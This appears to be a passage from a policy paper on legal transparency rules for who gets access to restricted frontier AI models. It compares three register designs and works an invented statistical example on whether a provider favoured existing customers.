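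The bill handles redactions better than the state laws do. Like those laws, it requires developers to justify redactions, but it also requires them to send the department a full copy. Its redaction rules do not require anyone to approve the redactions, however. If providers had to wait for approval before giving anyone access, a backlog could leave defenders without the model. A request for secrecy could instead take effect at once and lapse if the regulator rejected it.

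Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require a stated reason and a time limit for anything a company withholds. Both they and De Mooy would let officials classify the contents of a record but not its existence. That rule should work for almost every decision about access. It would have been too rigid for the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, because even announcing that they existed carried some risk. In such cases, a law could let an official with the right clearance postpone the public notice for 30 days at a time. The regulator would publish the number of postponements each year so people could see whether a rare exception had become routine.

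### Checking the record, appeals and penalties

An auditor can check a register against the provider's logs. Every account that has used a restricted model should match an entry, and the provider should explain any that doesn't. The FRONTIER Act already has suitable rules for hiring auditors, under which the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other and payment cannot depend on the findings. But its yearly audit covers only whether a developer followed its safety framework, so a drafter would have to add access decisions. The auditor should also read a sample of refusals, because a complete and accurate register can still record unfair decisions.

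The FRONTIER Act also gives developers a good way to challenge the government. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer could ask for a quick hearing after an emergency order, and the department would have to justify it. The developer could then go to court. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The hospital group would have no similar rights, even if the order had cut off its access.

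In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six AI companies and found that few had adequate appeals for researchers whose accounts they had suspended. They recommended a fast track for researchers and, in the longer term, an access programme run through an independent intermediary. They also noted that companies can favour research that is less threatening to their business, a problem an intermediary would help with.

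The lightest recourse for a refused applicant is a written reason that cites a published criterion. A stronger version adds a second review by someone who did not make the first decision and does not work in sales. An outside body could go further and order the provider to reconsider. Ordering the provider to admit an applicant would be riskier, since the outside body may know much less than the provider about how people misuse the model.

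Appeals take staff time. If a provider refused 690 applicants and one in five appealed, it would have 138 more cases to review. Detailed reasons for a refusal could help impostors, so a provider should be able to withhold a reason that is based on signs of fraud, as long as the regulator can see it.

Penalties need careful wording. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day when a developer breaks its transparency rules. If each late entry counted as a violation, a provider that filed 210 entries one day late could owe up to $210 million. A law could treat a late filing as one violation and reserve the highest penalties for a provider that knowingly hid a recipient.

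Penalties can also be too low to deter large developers. The same bill sets a fine of $10,000 a day for a missing registration statement, or $3.65 million a year. That is little for a company that has taken in more than $5 billion over three years, which is part of the bill's test for the largest developers. Another bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, creates no new penalties and relies on the Federal Trade Commission's existing powers, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. This makes the bill simpler, but it sets no penalty suited to the offence.

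Fining a government agency would achieve little, since taxpayers would pay. If an agency fails to report, De Mooy suggests notifying an inspector general or Congress. If the failures continued, the programme would expire unless Congress approved it again. Expiry is a stronger threat, although Congress may be reluctant to end a security programme over late reports.

### Three complete designs

The table shows three of the many ways to combine these choices. Each design would bind both providers and the government. The deadlines are only illustrations.

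| | Published criteria | Criteria, totals and a confidential register | Public register of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duty starts | Before applications open | At the first real internal use or outside access | At the first outside access |
| What the public sees | Purpose, criteria, procedure and standard terms | The same, with totals for applications, refusals and waiting times | The same as the first design, with recipients' names, tiers and start dates |
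| What the regulator sees | Nothing more | Every application, with reasons and terms, and the number of staff with access | The names of exempt recipients |
| How soon | Before any change takes effect | Register entries within ten days, totals every quarter | Names within 30 days, unless exempt |
| What stays secret | Signs of fraud and details of security | The same, with names, individual terms and very small totals | Individuals, intelligence agencies and organisations at particular risk, with a review every six months |
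| How anyone checks it | Complaints from applicants | A yearly audit of logs and refusals | Scrutiny by journalists and competitors, and an audit of exemptions |
| What refused applicants get | A written reason | A written reason, a second review and the right to complain to the regulator | A written reason |
| Penalties | For false or missing criteria | For late entries, and much more for deliberate omissions | For missing names and false claims to an exemption |

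A requirement to publish access criteria would be the easiest to introduce, but outsiders could not tell whether a provider followed its own criteria. As with drug companies' early-access policies, a provider could publish everything the law required and still refuse everyone.

The second design resembles the system for dangerous pathogens. It is the only one of the three that would collect refusals, individual terms and internal use in one place. It would also cost the most to run. The regulator would need staff who could protect the register and understand the models, and the public would depend on the regulator to act on what it found.

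With a public register of names, a journalist could compare the list with a provider's investors on the day it came out, whether or not an official was willing to investigate. But the exemptions would be hard to get right. If they covered every hospital, utility and small security firm, the rest of the list would be mostly large companies whose names people could have guessed. If they were narrower, some vulnerable organisations would either become easier targets or stay out of the programme. This design would also be the most likely to be challenged in American courts as compelled speech.

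### A worked example

Suppose a provider receives 900 applications for access to a restricted model, some from existing customers, and admits 210 of the applicants. The figures below are invented.

| | Admitted existing customers | Admitted others |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | 50 of 60 (83%) | 125 of 150 (83%) |
| Everyone else | 10 of 40 (25%) | 25 of 650 (4%) |
| Total | 60 of 100 (60%) | 150 of 800 (19%) |

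The bottom row shows that existing customers were more than three times as likely to get in, but this isn't strong evidence of favouritism. Customers would have done better overall even if the provider had ignored whether applicants were customers, because 60% of the customers who applied ran critical infrastructure, compared with 19% of other applicants, and the provider admitted most infrastructure applicants, customers or not.

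If the provider had admitted customers at the same rate as non-customers in each group, it would have admitted 50 from critical infrastructure and one or two from elsewhere, or about 52 in total. It actually admitted 60, which leaves about eight admissions to explain. Applying the overall rate for non-customers to all 100 customers would have given only 19 expected admissions and left 41 to explain.

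The gap outside critical infrastructure is still large, at 25% against 4%, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the provider had picked its 35 successful applicants in that group at random, about two would have been customers, and the probability of ten or more would be well below one in 10,000.

There could still be an innocent explanation. Customers might have better security, the provider might already have checked their identities, or many of the 650 others might have been merely curious. But the sales team might also have recommended big spenders. The totals can't distinguish between these explanations, though they can help an auditor choose which files to read. A random sample of 60 of the 900 files would probably contain at most one of the eight or so unexplained admissions. An auditor who read all 35 successful applications from outside critical infrastructure would see all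 of the unexplained admissions, and could then compare them with similar applications that the provider refused.

Equal admission rates in critical infrastructure also don't prove that the provider was fair, because it might have admitted its 50 customers in April and the 125 others in August. The register therefore needs to include admission dates.

The provider could also improve its figures by reclassifying customers. If it moved the ten successful customers from the second row to the first, it would report admitting 60 of 70 customers in critical infrastructure, or 86%, and none of the remaining 30. The suspicious gap would disappear even though the provider had changed no decisions. The law should therefore define each sector, or use an official list, and let the auditor check how the provider classified applicants.

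Each of the three designs would reveal something different about this programme:

- **Published criteria** would tell applicants that critical infrastructure had priority, but none of the numbers would come out. A refused hospital would get a reason, but could not find out whether customers with the same weakness had been admitted.
- **Criteria, totals and a confidential register** would make the whole table public, if the law required separate figures by sector and for existing customers. If it required only overall totals, the public would see the misleading gap of 60% to 19%. The regulator could investigate the rest from the files.
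- **A public register of names** would list up to 210 organisations. Someone who knew the provider's customers could work out that they made up 29% of the list. But without the refusals, nobody could tell that customers were only 11% of applicants, or compare the rates of admission.

Exemptions would make the public register even less useful for this purpose. If all 175 infrastructure recipients were exempt, the list would contain 35 names, ten of them customers. The customers' share would again be 29%, even though the provider had treated customers and others alike in one group and very differently in the other. Readers could still learn things from the names that the totals don't show, for example that four of the ten customers had the same owner, which had invested in the provider.

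Totals can identify recipients too. Suppose the 50 infrastructure customers were 22 power companies, 17 healthcare organisations, ten communications companies and one water utility. If the provider had only one water utility among its customers, publishing the "1" would be almost the same as naming it. Leaving that number blank would not help, because anyone could subtract the other three from 50. The provider would have to combine water with another sector.

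A zero can be just as revealing. If the provider refused all four ports that applied, anyone who knew that a particular port had applied would know that it did not have the model. Comparing two reports could also identify a recipient. If the total for communications rose from ten to eleven in a quarter when only one phone company was known to have applied, readers could guess that this company was the new recipient.

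A simple safeguard would be to publish a category only if it included at least ten admissions and ten refusals, and otherwise to combine it with another. The table of 900 applicants would only just meet this threshold, since its smallest numbers are ten customers admitted from outside critical infrastructure and ten refused within it. Ten is arbitrary. A higher number would protect recipients better but hide more sectors, including some that most need attention. Congress might well want to know that only one water utility had access, so the regulator should be able to tell the relevant committee in private.
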